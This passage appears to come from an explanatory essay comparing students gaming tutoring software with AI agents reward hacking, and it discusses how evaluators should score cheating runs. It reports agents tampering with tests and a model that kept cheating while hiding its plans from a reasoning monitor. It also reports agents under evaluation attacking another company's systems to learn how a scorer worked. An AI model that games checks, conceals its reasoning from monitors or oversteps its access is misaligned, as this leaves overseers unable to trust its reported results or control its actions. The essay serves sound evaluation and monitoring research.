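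Such traps can also test monitors that look for cheating, because evaluators know that every pass is a violation. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. On long tasks, a suspicious edit may be one of dozens, and the agent often gives a plausible reason for it.

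In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), a monitor that could read the model's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The researchers then penalized the model in training when the monitor flagged its reasoning. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. Twenty years earlier, Baker and colleagues had warned that students might respond in much the same way.

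The consequences can extend beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked another company's systems. METR judged that they did so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Student goals and training rewards

Baker and colleagues considered three reasons why students game the tutor. A student may care more about finishing and looking successful than about learning. She may have decided after early failures that she is bad at mathematics, and avoid the difficult steps. Or she may be bored. The 2004 data counted against boredom, because students who gamed often spent about as much time on other distractions (15%) as students who never gamed (14%). The data did not distinguish between the other two reasons, and Baker later concluded that gaming probably has many causes.

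An AI agent's training explains its use of shortcuts more directly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and an automatic scorer rewards the successful attempts, which makes similar behavior more likely. If the scorer accepts a shortcut, training strengthens it as it would a real solution. Students who type 1, 2, 3, 4 have not been trained to do so by thousands of rewards, so a teacher has to change their minds, whereas a developer can remove some of the cause by fixing the flawed scorers used in training.

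A student who games the tutor by clicking for hints on a step she could have solved gets marked wrong, so the tutor underestimates what she knows. Reward hacking, by contrast, normally raises an agent's score, because the scorer accepts the result. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, in *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge*, predicted state test scores from tutor data with a correlation of 0.7. They suspected that students' gaming had lowered some of the predictions, and wanted to correct for it.

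Telling students to stop gaming the software works only under some conditions. A colleague of Baker's said that when she told students in her laboratory to stop, they did. In classrooms, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. An evaluator who finds that an agent follows a "do not exploit the tests" instruction has a result like the one from the laboratory, and still needs to know whether the agent would behave the same way if it had no sign that anyone was checking.

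Blocking access has the same advantages and drawbacks for agents as for students. Hiding the tests from the agent nearly eliminated cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, but tests also help honest programmers, just as the final hint helps honest students. Letting the agent read the tests but not change them is a compromise. It prevents tampering, but the agent can still write code that works only on the cases it can see.

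### How to score a run that cheated

The way evaluators count cheating runs can affect a model's score more than the differences between models do. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating runs. For a skilled person, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of work, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks.

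Counting cheating runs as failures gives the lowest estimate, counting them as successes gives the highest, and discarding them gives one in between. An invented example shows why the estimates can differ so much. Suppose an agent honestly completes 50% of ten-hour tasks, fails 20% and cheats on 30%. Suppose also that its log-odds of success fall by 0.5 whenever task length doubles, and that cheating raises them equally at every length.

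| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on ten-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 10 hours |
| Discard | 71% | 36 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 68 hours |

Success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. At the top of the range, the estimate also depends on extrapolation because METR's suite has few tasks longer than 16 hours.

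Counting the runs as failures is reasonable when the claim is that the agent does what people ask. It is even a little generous to the agent, since a customer usually notices a failure but may rely on a fake success. But it doesn't show that the agent *cannot* do a task, because the agent may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have done properly.

Educational testers have mostly preferred to discard. Some students guess on a test without reading the questions, and testers can recognize this from answers that come too quickly. *Individual Score Validity* (2014) describes a method by Wise and DeMars that builds response time into the scoring formula. In its usual form, the formula is

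P(correct) = s × P(θ) + (1 − s) / k,

where s is 1 if the student took long enough to have tried and 0 if not, P(θ) is the usual probability for a student of ability θ, and k is the number of options. For a rapid guess, the probability is 1/k whatever the student's ability, so the answer has no effect on the estimate of her ability. The method fitted the data better than the standard formula. Suppose a student gets 14 of 20 questions right when she tries and 2 of 10 when she guesses. Her raw score is 53%, but the method would base its estimate on the 70%.

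Discarding cheating runs can bias a score, as discarding the Werewolf timeouts could. If an agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, the discarded runs are mostly ones it would have failed, and the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. The same bias could arise with students, since one hypothesis in the 2004 study was that they game the steps they find hardest.

Reporting cheating separately gives readers all three shares, in this example 50% honest successes, 20% failures and 30% cheating, so they can calculate whichever score suits their claim. It also prevents a developer from improving the headline number by making its model cheat more or less often. Where possible, the evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks for every model in the comparison, because the repaired test is slightly different.

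All of these treatments depend on detecting the cheating. If a monitor in the example caught 60% of the cheating runs and the evaluator counted those as failures, the 12 undetected cheating runs in every 100 would still count as successes. The reported score would be 62%, although the agent had honestly completed only 50% of the runs. Published scores should therefore be reported with the monitor's detection rate, measured on tasks of similar length.
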